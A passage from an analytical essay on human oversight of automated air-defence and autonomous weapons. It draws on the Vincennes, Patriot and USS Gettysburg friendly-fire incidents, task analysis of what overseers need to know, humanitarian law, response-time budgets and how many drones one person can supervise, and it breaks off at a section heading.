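The board also blamed the 2003 losses on unreliable IFF and on air-defence units that did not share what they knew. The Indian air-power institute CAPSS (2026) points out that two decades later, the ships and aircraft around the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea all had Link 16, a network for sharing positions, and a newer form of IFF. The Gettysburg, which was in charge of the group's air defence, nevertheless fired on two of the carrier's F/A-18s as they returned shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other missed the second jet by one or two aircraft lengths.

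The Navy published its investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a detailed account. Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. IFF had also failed repeatedly, and the group had done little about it. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were nonetheless working. People aboard the Gettysburg also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. When two jets appeared as "unknown" during a night of Houthi drones and missiles, the label seemed to mean they were hostile, though it could equally have meant that the identification equipment was broken.

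The watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew fired the two missiles within about a minute of each other, leaving little time to reconsider after the first, but they had had hours before that to discover that their tactical picture was unreliable.

The lawyer was the first person on the carrier group's staff to notice something seriously wrong, on seeing friendly symbols on a track that someone had labelled an anti-ship missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the staff's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

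The investigators concluded that the ship's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They also judged that his decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent given what he knew, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy's summary, which Seawaves reproduces, also cites a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain's understanding of the situation hard enough. The ship had returned to the Red Sea only three days earlier, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and had trained too little with the group since rejoining it.

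### Where awareness failed

The table places each failure on Endsley's three levels of awareness. The checks in the last column are inferences from the investigations.

| Incident | What failed | What could have revealed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Perception: the crew reported the wrong altitude and identity. | Reading the altitude from a console twice, a few seconds apart |
| Patriot and Tornado | Understanding: the crew did not realise how much the "missile" label could cover. | Asking a unit with a fuller picture of the airspace |
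| Patriot and F/A-18 | Projection: the officer did not expect a ready launcher to fire. | Confirming each battery's mode before giving the order |
| Gettysburg | Understanding: the crew did not connect "unknown" with faulty identification equipment. | Querying a known friendly aircraft, or asking the carrier which jets were still airborne |

On the Vincennes, a wrong conclusion also caused mistakes at the earlier levels, where people take in the data. Once people believed that an F-14 was attacking, some of them misread or misremembered the aircraft's altitude, and a more accurate radar would not have prevented this.

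Most of these checks would have taken seconds. The Tornado crew had the hardest one because their communications were poor. The others mainly needed a reason to doubt what they believed.

### Why monitoring is difficult

Experiments help explain why people who supervise a machine do not develop that doubt. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, software that recommends or makes decisions, to help with it. They varied how much control people kept. When the software failed, those who had only monitored it took longer to make decisions by themselves. They had also understood the situation less well, although they had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference mainly to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively watching the software solve it. At the invented airbase, the equivalent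 would be the sergeant who can report that the north camera is offline but has not realised how that affects the hostile label.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people did worse when the automation failed and were less aware of the situation. These losses seemed most likely once the machine began choosing actions as well as analysing information. Patriot's automatic mode is well beyond that point. The meta-analysis summarised results by their statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effect but doesn't estimate how many failures a particular crew would miss.

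A lack of vigilance is the most familiar explanation. In 2004, the general in charge of Army air-defence training asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, like Puscas, considers it unrealistic to expect such sustained alertness. But boredom explains only some failures, because overseers can also lose track when too much is happening. The crew of the Vincennes were overloaded, and the crew of the Gettysburg had been dealing with real attacks that evening.

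A more specific problem is confusion over modes. The same action has different effects in different modes, so a person who has lost track of the mode will predict the wrong effect. The order to bring the Patriot launchers to ready would have been harmless if the system had needed someone's approval to fire. At the invented airbase, switching a launcher back on after maintenance could have the same result as the Patriot order if the sergeant had forgotten that the system was in automatic mode.

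Skills also fade when people don't use them. An Army briefing after the 2003 losses found that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army had made matters worse, Hawley recounts, by reducing its crews' training and experience after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, on the common but mistaken assumption that more automation requires less expertise. Operators need to understand an automated system quite deeply to know when to overrule it.

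Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is clearest in the Tornado case, where the Army had taught it. Background knowledge of AI also affects it. In an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a trained crew. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of short introductory courses, which might move operators from suspicion to overconfidence.

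Rejecting a system that is right can be just as dangerous. An operator who insists on examining every track during a mass missile attack will let some of the missiles through. Organisations can make the same mistake. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, stopped the units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley considers that this took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. Luckily, no more missiles came. Puscas expects machine learning to worsen both over-trust and under-trust, partly because a system that continues to learn may stop behaving as its operator expects.

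### Have operators been given an impossible job?

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that failures like these follow from decades of automating air defence. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, including the Patriot and the system aboard the Vincennes. As machines took over more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it, leaving them with what Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators have very little to do, but may suddenly have only seconds to judge the output of a process too fast and complicated to follow.

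Bode and Watts also argue that armed forces have come to treat this reduced role as normal without ever openly deciding that it should be, and that this habit could undercut any standard of human control that diplomats agree on. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system makes targeting decisions and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choices. They consider strict training necessary but "not a panacea".

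The Patriot cases support them strongly. The Tornado crew met none of the three conditions. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and does not oppose automated air defence, reaches a similar conclusion from inside the Army, calling reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects.

The Vincennes is a weaker example. Its crew had plenty to do, and its captain had already held his fire at 20 miles, where he had planned to shoot. Relying more on the machine might have saved the airliner. Bode and Watts also studied systems because they had failed, so their cases can't show how often operators caught a mistake in time. The claim of an unspoken norm is plausible, but it is an interpretation of how militaries behave and is harder to test than the claim about operators.

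The main reply is that training and doctrine, meaning an armed force's standing instructions for using a weapon, can change the outcome. Its supporters compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 Georgetown University study by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, makes this comparison and highlights the Army's greater readiness to rely on automation. Aegis crews can decide in advance how much the system may do by itself against each kind of threat, under rules that the ship's captain approves. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. Its logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaken identity was much less likely.

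That comparison only partly supports the reply. It mixes doctrine with engineering, since the Army could not have used options that Patriot lacked. The Vincennes and the Gettysburg were also both Aegis ships. Navy practice may well prevent the kind of accidental launch that destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003, but on those two ships it did not prevent crews from convincing themselves of a false picture of the situation and then firing deliberately.

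The training records are mixed as well. The Vincennes held the highest readiness rating when it left for the Gulf. However, it had missed two regional exercises because it left early, and one officer in its air-defence team had not completed the qualification for his post. Investigators still considered the ship adequately trained. The Gettysburg's lack of practice with its group, by contrast, was one of the main findings against it. A readiness rating is evidence that a crew has completed a programme, but the programme may not have covered a situation like the one the Vincennes faced, in which an airliner climbed out of a military airfield during a gunfight.

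The Army's reforms after 2003 come closest to a direct test. The Army added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch, put similar incidents into training and taught operators to question the system's labels. Hawley welcomes these changes but reports that training hardly got longer and that the Army still reassigns people before they become truly proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates from before and after the reforms, so they may have helped a good deal without preventing every repeat.

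Bode and Watts are right about Patriot as the Army used it in 2003, and probably about any weapon that relies on one operator to catch a rare mistake within a minute. "Impossibly" is too strong for air defence in general, because better training and simple checks could have exposed several of these errors. Training can teach a crew to ask which mode a battery is in, but how much time they have to ask depends mainly on the weapon's design and the limits on its use.

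### Warning signs

Investigators found most of these weaknesses only after someone had fired on the wrong aircraft. A supervisor or auditor could look for similar ones during ordinary shifts and drills:

- Operators on the same shift disagree about which mode the weapon is in, or cannot name the action that would let it fire.
- A sensor, IFF or data-link fault has lasted for weeks without any change in procedure, or is missing from the handover notes.
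- People repeat a colleague's identification or altitude report without checking their own console.
- Junior staff mention doubts after a drill that they did not voice during it.
- The logs show that operators accept every label the system gives, or reject nearly all of them.
- Training includes no false alarms and no friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.
- A crew that loses contact with headquarters carries on under the same firing rules.
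- In a drill, an order to cease fire takes minutes because nobody is sure who should give it.

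## List the information each decision needs

Most of the crews in these incidents had plenty of data but lacked one or two facts that might have changed their minds. A designer can look for such facts in advance by listing the decisions an overseer has to make and the information each one needs. The standard method is goal-directed task analysis. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) applies it to the controllers who guide aircraft between airports, in enough detail for others to copy the procedure.

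### How the analysis works

The analyst writes down the person's goals and breaks them into subgoals. Each subgoal involves decisions, each decision raises questions, and each question calls for information at Endsley's three levels. One of the controllers' goals was to avoid collisions, which meant assessing the separation between aircraft. One question was whether two aircraft were far enough apart vertically. To answer it, a controller had to project the vertical distance between them along their routes. The projection depended on each aircraft's current altitude, its assigned altitude, how fast it was climbing or descending, and how accurate the altitude reading was.

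Most of the content comes from experts, who tend to generalise when describing their work. Endsley and Rodgers therefore replayed real incidents to help eight experienced controllers remember details, interviewed each for 90 minutes and invited them back to correct the results. They also compared the analysis with seven recorded simulations to find anything the controllers had forgotten to mention. The developers of a new autonomous weapon may not find eight people who have overseen one, but they could interview operators of similar air-defence systems, along with an air traffic controller and an engineer who knows the targeting software.

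The list has to go beyond the raw data the screen should show, because people can also misuse the information displayed. Endsley and Rodgers cite a study of controllers' errors in which 14% involved misidentifying information on the radar display and 47% involved using displayed information inappropriately.

Endsley and Rodgers left out where the controllers got their information because they wanted the analysis to depend as little as possible on existing technology. Someone building oversight for a particular weapon has to add the source of each item, how accurate it must be, and the age beyond which the overseer should no longer rely on it.

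### The airbase and its overseer's decisions

The invented airbase system fires at hostile drones that come within 2 km. It may engage only objects, never people. Crewed aircraft are also objects, so the commander's order has to exclude them explicitly. In automatic mode, the console announces each launch so that the sergeant, the only overseer on shift, can veto it.

The sergeant's goals are to keep drones from hitting the base and to keep the system from hitting anything other than those drones. The sergeant makes five decisions to meet these goals.

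| Decision | What the sergeant does | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Let it continue | Nothing | Is the next target really a drone? Is the system working as its testers expected? |
| Narrow its limits | Closes a sector, or requires approval for some launches | Where has the system become unreliable? Would the change leave a gap in the defence? |
| Pause | Holds all launches but keeps the sensors running | Could a friendly aircraft be nearby? What could reach the base in the meantime? |
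| Stop | Vetoes one launch, or ends automatic mode | Is this target unlawful or unintended? Has the system become unpredictable? |
| Hand over | Passes control to another operator, or refers a decision to the commander | Am I still fit to do this? Does the next person know about every fault? |

Letting the system continue belongs on the list because a sergeant who does nothing has still allowed the launch. The questions about gaps in the defence matter too, because if the analyst listed only the information that could justify a veto, the sergeant could not judge how a veto might endanger the people on the base.

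Narrowing the limits is easy to overlook. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) worked with firefighters and other emergency responders to identify how people should supervise rescue drones. Their paper, *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, gives the example of an operator who withdraws some of a drone's permissions in weather that its vision software hasn't been suitably trained for. At the airbase, the sergeant could respond to the failed north camera by requiring approval for every launch to the north, while the system kept defending the other sides automatically.

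### What the law adds

Operators may not think to mention everything the law requires them to find out, so the analyst should also derive questions from the law itself. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. These rules cover the airbase even though it is only defending itself, because Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, counts defensive acts of violence as attacks.

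The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so someone has to know what an object is as well as how it moves. Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. At the airbase, that harm would come mainly from falling wreckage and interceptors that miss, so someone has to know who is underneath. The rules on precautions require people to do everything feasible to check both. The ICRC holds that their information must be up to date until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. This is a legal reason to set a maximum age for every item of information.

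Article 57(2)(b) of the protocol covers changes after planning ends. People must call off or interrupt an attack once it is "apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a medical helicopter does, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, stresses that this duty binds those who carry out an attack as well as those who plan it. For example, an aircrew that sees a protective emblem on its target has to suspend the attack and ask for confirmation. Quéguiner also describes a NATO pilot in 1999 who noticed a church beside the targeted radar after launching a weapon, and steered the weapon into some woods. Information can therefore still be useful after launch if the operator can divert the weapon.

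Overseers have a duty to do everything feasible to obtain information. This duty largely prevents an overseer with a blank screen from escaping responsibility by arguing that nothing became "apparent".

Lawyers disagree about how much of the checking a commander can finish by activation. The ICRC argues that people must make the legal assessments before then, because the weapon afterwards selects targets on its own. The commander must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and picking out the individual target. Nobody can do the last until the system has found a particular object, so Sari concludes that verification cannot be finished at activation.

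Sari's view fits the airbase better because there is no helicopter to verify at dusk. But the list is much the same on either view, because the ICRC also wants designs that let the user monitor the circumstances and deactivate the weapon in time. To do that, the sergeant needs evidence about each object.

### The list for the airbase

All the numbers in this table are invented. "Operating limits" are the conditions in which tests have shown that the system works.

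| Information | Decision it could change | Source | Accuracy needed | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State:** mode, launchers able to fire, remaining authority to fire | Continue, stop | Launchers; order loaded into the system | Exact | 1 second |
| **State:** sensors working in each direction | Narrow limits | Self-tests; regular checks against a known object | Every fault that leaves a sector without a sensor | 10 seconds |
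| **Environment:** position, height and speed of objects within 10 km | Stop | Radar | Position within 200 m | 1 second |
| **Environment:** whether an object has people on board | Pause, stop | Cameras, radio, identification signals | Any credible sign of a crew counts | Until the radar loses the object |
| **Environment:** friendly and civilian flights | Narrow limits, pause | Base tower, civilian controllers, ambulance service | Route within 1 km, time within 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
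| **Environment:** people below a likely interception | Narrow limits, stop | Maps, patrols, cameras | Enough to tell an occupied field from an empty one | 1 minute |
| **Environment:** approaching drones, and other defences against them | Continue, pause | Headquarters, neighbouring units | Direction and rough number | 30 seconds |
| **Behaviour:** each object's label and the evidence for it | Narrow limits, stop | Targeting software | The rule and sensors the system actually used | 1 second |
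| **Behaviour:** next target and launch time | Stop | Firing queue | Within 2 seconds | 1 second |
| **Behaviour:** whether weather, interference and number of objects are within operating limits | Narrow limits, hand over | Weather station, radio receivers, test records | Fine enough to compare with each limit | 5 minutes |

The greatest age of a position depends on how far the object could have moved since the radar measured it:

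greatest age = (tolerable error − sensor error) ÷ speed

Suppose the sergeant can tolerate an error of 200 m, the radar is accurate to 100 m and the fastest friendly aircraft near the base fly at 100 m/s. The reading can then be up to one second old, because these aircraft cover the remaining 100 m in that time.

A similar calculation works for the flight list. If the nearest hospital helipad is 15 km away and the helicopter flies at 50 metres per second, it will come within the system's 2 km range 260 seconds after take-off. If the base updates the list every five minutes, the flight might not appear until after the system could have fired at it. Updating it every two minutes would give the sergeant at least 140 seconds' notice.

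An identification doesn't go out of date in the same way, because a helicopter remains a helicopter, but it is valid only while the radar follows the object without a break. If two objects cross on the screen or one briefly disappears, the sergeant may attach one object's identity to another.

The source column can reveal problems that are missing from the accuracy figures. For instance, the mode should come from the launchers, because a record of the last command shows only which mode someone ordered.

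### What to cut and what to keep

The list can be shortened by removing any item whose most alarming plausible value would not change what the overseer does. This rules out the interceptors' serial numbers. It also rules out the temperature inside a camera, as long as the system reports the fault that overheating would cause. Such items can go on a maintenance page, because on the main display they would only distract the sergeant.

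Van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath's *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions* likewise treats the awareness a person requires as a subset of that person's information needs. In their scheme, the required awareness depends partly on the individual, so a display that suits an experienced sergeant may be too sparse for a new one.

Some knowledge never changes during a shift and can come from training. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, distinguish between what an operator learns from the display and what the operator already knows about how the system works. The sergeant should learn in training how the system labels objects using radar alone, while the display should show that the system is now relying on radar alone to the north. Endsley and Rodgers excluded fixed knowledge from their analysis,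 so anyone who uses their method needs a second list of that knowledge for the trainers.

Designers can also cut too much. An item is needed if it could change a decision, even if it never has. On most nights no friendly aircraft flies near the airbase, so a designer who studied six months of records might find that the flight list had never changed a decision, but the overseer would still need it on the night of the helicopter.

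Endsley and Rodgers warn that an item can become secondary for a while but never irrelevant, because the operator must notice when it becomes important again. They cite a near-collision between two airliners. The controller knew the planes might conflict but became absorbed in secondary tasks. One pilot swerved in time, and 24 people were injured.

Moses and Shamo offer a more systematic way to find omissions. They require an operator's knowledge to be true ("sound") and sufficient to recognise any state that breaks the system's specifications ("adequate"). An operator can tell two situations apart only if some of the available information differs between them. In their example, a brake-fluid warning light may be faulty, so when it is off, the driver cannot tell whether the tank is full or the tank is empty and the light is broken.

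To apply this at the airbase, an analyst would pair each situation in which the system should fire with a similar one in which it should not. With the north camera offline, an attacking drone and a medical helicopter could both appear as low, slow objects without an identification signal. If the sergeant has no flight list or radio contact, nothing on the console distinguishes them, so the list of information for this decision is inadequate. Passing the test would show only that the necessary information was available, because Moses and Shamo assume the operator reads and understands the display.

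An independent checklist can help find other gaps. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and studies into six broad categories, which also fit 412 of another 448 requirements. One category is monitoring the performance of the team, including its human members, which the airbase table omits. The controllers in the 1994 study mentioned their own fatigue, but Endsley and Rodgers limited their final list to changing conditions in the outside environment. Fatigue could change the decision to hand over, and a tired sergeant may be a poor judge of it, so the shift supervisor should have that information. The taxonomy draws on bodies such as NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, so we can't expect it to reveal needs that come from the laws of war.

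### Who needs which item

The commander decides at dusk whether to activate the system, for how long, against what and with how many interceptors. The sergeant decides what to do about particular objects during the night, so the two roles need separate analyses. *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis with Army Brigade Officer Teams* describes this approach for several officers, each with their own goals and information requirements. In the rescue project of Agrawal and colleagues, two people use the same information differently. When a drone finds someone in a river, the drone commander checks the picture and decides whether the drone should keep tracking, while the incident commander decides where to send the boat.

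According to *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, both the operator and the commander need a thorough understanding of the weapon's functions and effects. The commander also needs forecasts, test results and the expected military advantage, most of which would be useless to a sergeant operating the weapon at night.

Proportionality is the hardest duty to divide. Quéguiner discusses an operation to destroy every bridge over a river, which brings a large advantage only if it destroys them all. A tank driver firing at one bridge cannot judge that advantage. Some lawyers conclude that the driver may rely on the planners, but Quéguiner argues that if the driver sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge, he must at least suspend the attack so that they can leave or his superiors can reconsider the order.

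At the airbase, the commander can similarly weigh the value of the defence against the risk to a nearby village. The sergeant doesn't have to repeat that calculation, but does need to know what the commander assumed and how to tell when it is no longer true. If the commander assumed no friendly aircraft would fly before dawn, the written order should say so and tell the sergeant to pause and call if one appears. If the commander assumed the fields north of the base would be empty, the order should say that too.

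Sometimes the person farther from the target notices a problem first. In April 1999, NATO aircraft attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia that planners believed was military. The planners then began to doubt this because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look, then called off all attacks when they learned that some of the vehicles were civilian. Quéguiner approves of the suspension but notes that the doubts should have arisen before the first attacks. The commander at the airbase may likewise learn something during the night that the sergeant cannot see, so the two need a way to reach each other quickly.

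### Can a list supply judgment?

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI and human-machine interaction for decades, would object that recognising a lawful target takes more than data. In a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) argues that military rules never fully specify the situations to which they apply. A soldier ordered to spare civilians must interpret what is happening to tell who is a civilian. The law does not define civilians in a way that a programmer could turn into code, and Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. A machine needs unambiguous conditions in advance, so Suchman concludes that weapons that select human targets by themselves violate the law and that states should prohibit them.

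Suchman's argument about machines also applies to the list, which is another specification written in advance. An overseer could not tell from the table whether a soldier stumbling forward with one hand raised is surrendering, wounded or about to attack. Even a white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC notes that some states regard it as a sign of surrender and others only as a request to negotiate.

The best reply is that a person supplies the judgment, and the list ensures that they have evidence to interpret. Human interpretation can also go badly wrong, as it did aboard the Vincennes, and an accurate altitude reading is a good way to check a convincing story. Designers can also choose targets that need less interpretation. Suchman sets aside defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device posing an imminent threat, and at first sight the airbase system is one of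 them.

However, it qualifies only while the signals are unambiguous. Once the north camera has failed, the system can confuse a helicopter with a drone, and Suchman counts vehicles with people inside as human targets. One broken sensor can therefore move the weapon outside her exception during a shift. This is a strong reason to put the evidence for each label on the sergeant's list, and to narrow the limits whenever that evidence becomes ambiguous.

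Part of the objection is out of date. Suchman wrote in 2016 that there was no evidence of progress in giving machines this kind of awareness, and AI has since become much better at interpreting images and language in context. But that progress doesn't help an analyst foresee every question an overseer may face, especially when an enemy is trying to defeat the analyst's assumptions. For example, an attacker who learned of the medical flights could send a drone along the same route. Overseers therefore need instructions for situations the table doesn't cover, such as whom to call and whether they may pause the defence while they wait for an answer.

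The objection remains very strong for weapons that target people, because so much depends on what a gesture means or what a person intends. For the airbase, the objection matters mainly because of Suchman's point that lawful judgment takes time and automation keeps reducing the time available. A sergeant who receives all ten items four seconds before launch has little chance to interpret them.

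## Check that there is time to notice, understand and stop

Whether an overseer has long enough to act is largely a matter of arithmetic, and a designer can do the sums before building anything. The time budget holds if:

time to notice + understand + decide + send and execute the command ≤ time from the first visible sign of a problem to the point of no return

The left side includes the equipment's response time as well as the person's, since a stop command takes time to reach the weapon and work. The point of no return, on the right side, is the last moment at which a stop command can still prevent the harm. For an interceptor that nobody can call back, that moment is the launch. It comes later if an operator can steer the weapon away in flight, as the NATO pilot did in 1999.

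Designers should measure the time an operator has to intervene from the moment a trained person looking at the console could tell that something was wrong. They can easily start too early, for example when an object first appears on the radar. That may be long before anything on the screen suggests that the system will fire at the object by mistake, and the operator can't react to the mistake until then.

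### The budget at the airbase

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the airbase has received longer-range interceptors, so the system now launches when a drone is 4 km away instead of 2 km, and nobody can recall an interceptor after launch. Objects appear on the sergeant's display, with their labels, at 8 km. The sergeant therefore has to notice, understand and stop a wrong launch while the object flies 4 km, which takes 80 seconds at 50 m/s and 16 seconds at 250 m/s.

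In trials, a typical sergeant takes 4 seconds to notice a wrong label, 12 to understand it and 5 to decide, and the command takes another 2 seconds to reach the launcher and work. That makes 23 seconds at the median. At the 95th percentile the whole response takes 40 seconds, so one response in twenty is slower still. (Testers should time the whole response as well as its parts, because the medians of the parts don't always add up to the median of the whole.)

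| Objects approaching together | Time available | Median time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 50 m/s | 80 s | 23 s | 57 s |
| One at 250 m/s | 16 s | 23 s | 7 s too late |
| Three at 50 m/s, checked in turn | 80 s | 69 s | 11 s |
| Four at 50 m/s, checked in turn | 80 s | 92 s | 12 s too late |

If the slow object were a medical helicopter and the fast one a friendly jet, the sergeant would have a good chance of saving the helicopter but a poor chance of saving the jet. If the system did not label objects until they were 6 km away, the sergeant would have half as long in both cases. A typical response would still save the helicopter, but one response in twenty would not.

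The 12 seconds for understanding cover only evidence that is already on the screen. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, longer than the sergeant's slow response, but had no quick way to identify the aircraft. If the sergeant has to telephone the control tower, the time budget should include the call.

### Why slow responses matter more than the average

Stopping a launch ten seconds early is no better than stopping it one second early, but a command that arrives one second late can't stop it. Quick responses therefore can't make up for slow ones, even though they offset them in an average. If the sergeant had exactly 23 seconds, a typical response would just fit, and half of all stop commands would come too late.

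A few extra seconds help less than one might expect. Suppose the sergeant's response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. With a median of 23 seconds and a 95th percentile of 40, 30 seconds would still be too short more than one time in five. The 16 seconds available for the fast object would be enough only about one time in seven. Even the three slow objects, which seem to fit with 11 seconds to spare, would overrun nearly three times in ten.

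Operators are likely to respond more slowly in fog, during mass attacks and late in a shift, and some of those conditions also make the system more likely to make mistakes. A reviewer should therefore ask for the 95th percentile of response times in bad conditions, or a higher percentile if a single mistake could kill many people. The figure should include trials in which the operator never responded, because leaving them out makes operators look faster than they are.

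*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated attack drones. The time during which a drone needed help without its operator realising it averaged 264 seconds, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds. These figures may be totals for a half-hour session, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so they don't translate into seconds at a real console. But the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average, so the average would be a poor guide to the longest delays.

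### How many systems can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. The formula that Cummings and Mitchell started from is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person takes to correct the problem. If a machine can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the person can attend to three others in the meantime. The fan-out, or the number of machines one person can handle, is therefore four.

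This assumes that the person turns to each machine the moment it needs help. In practice a machine may have to wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the answer falls from 4 to 2.5 (60 ÷ 40 + 1), which in practice means two machines. Even the corrected figure is presented as an upper limit.

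When the researchers put their own measurements into the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the software helped. The 36% fall was for the version most like an operator-supervised weapon, in which the computer armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Automation had removed much of the work, but people still failed to notice problems, and this failure caused most of the waiting across all versions. The operators who struggled most had software that recommended schedule changes, and they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

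Olsen and Wood (2004) point out in *Fan-out* that interaction time tends to grow with the number of machines. Before solving a problem, a person has to review all the machines, choose one and remember what it was doing, and each step takes longer when there are more machines. A designer who times an operator with one weapon and puts the result into the formula will therefore overestimate how many weapons the operator can handle. Olsen and Wood also overestimated neglect time at first, because they measured how long simulated robots could run alone. Real users stepped in earlier, because they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot to get out of it.

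Fan-out has another limitation when applied to weapons, because a neglected weapon may fire at the wrong object while appearing to work perfectly, whereas a neglected search robot stops making progress. The longest safe gap between looks therefore depends on the time budget. For the slow object at the airbase, it is 80 − 40 = 40 seconds. If a routine look at another system takes 20 seconds, the sergeant can look at two others before returning, and so can supervise three in all, but only while nothing is wrong with the other two.

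### What trials have measured

The best field evidence is more encouraging. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In November 2021, at a mock town on a US Army base, commanders wearing virtual-reality headsets directed swarms of more than 100 ground robots and small drones, some of them simulated. An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload every few seconds, mostly from wearable sensors, and classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload.

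The overload came in bursts. During 35 minutes when distinguished visitors were watching, the share rose to 16.2%. The longest burst lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, more than three times the airbase's longest time budget. It happened when the team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles because the network kept failing. A small, malfunctioning swarm can therefore be harder to manage than a large one that works.

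Only two commanders took part in the trial, and both had helped develop the system. The robots searched for printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, civilians and other things, so nobody had to judge whether a real person was a lawful target. The trial is good evidence that a trained person can direct 100 robots, but much weaker evidence that the same person would notice one heading for the wrong target in time to stop it.

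Claims from more recent trials are bolder and come with less data. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200 drones (Morris, Gao and Cheng, *PLA Watch*, 2026). The state-owned company CETC claims that one person can control 96, and its engineers say the drones can finish the mission with no signal (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, 2026). Without a signal, the person may control the launch but cannot supervise what follows. In a far smaller American live-fire demonstration that same January, one operator commanded three types of explosive-carrying drone against inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop's report, *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), gives no figures for the operator's workload or awareness.

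Reported combat use is more modest still. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a Ukrainian unit that had used swarm software in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones. The software cut the crew from nine people to three, or one person per drone. Other units had flown up to eight drones together. *GURU* (2026) notes that American civil rules similarly bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

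No single limit suits every weapon, because the number a person can manage depends on the task, the display and how the swarm behaves. Sudden changes in the number also matter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and were asked for the colour of the one that vanished. Accuracy fell when the swarm had grown by eight or more since the previous clip. After a small decrease, people tended to report a higher workload than after no change. The task was artificial, but the result is a reason to test the sergeant with eight drones that appear at once after a quiet hour, as well as with a gradual build-up.

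### What to change when time is too short

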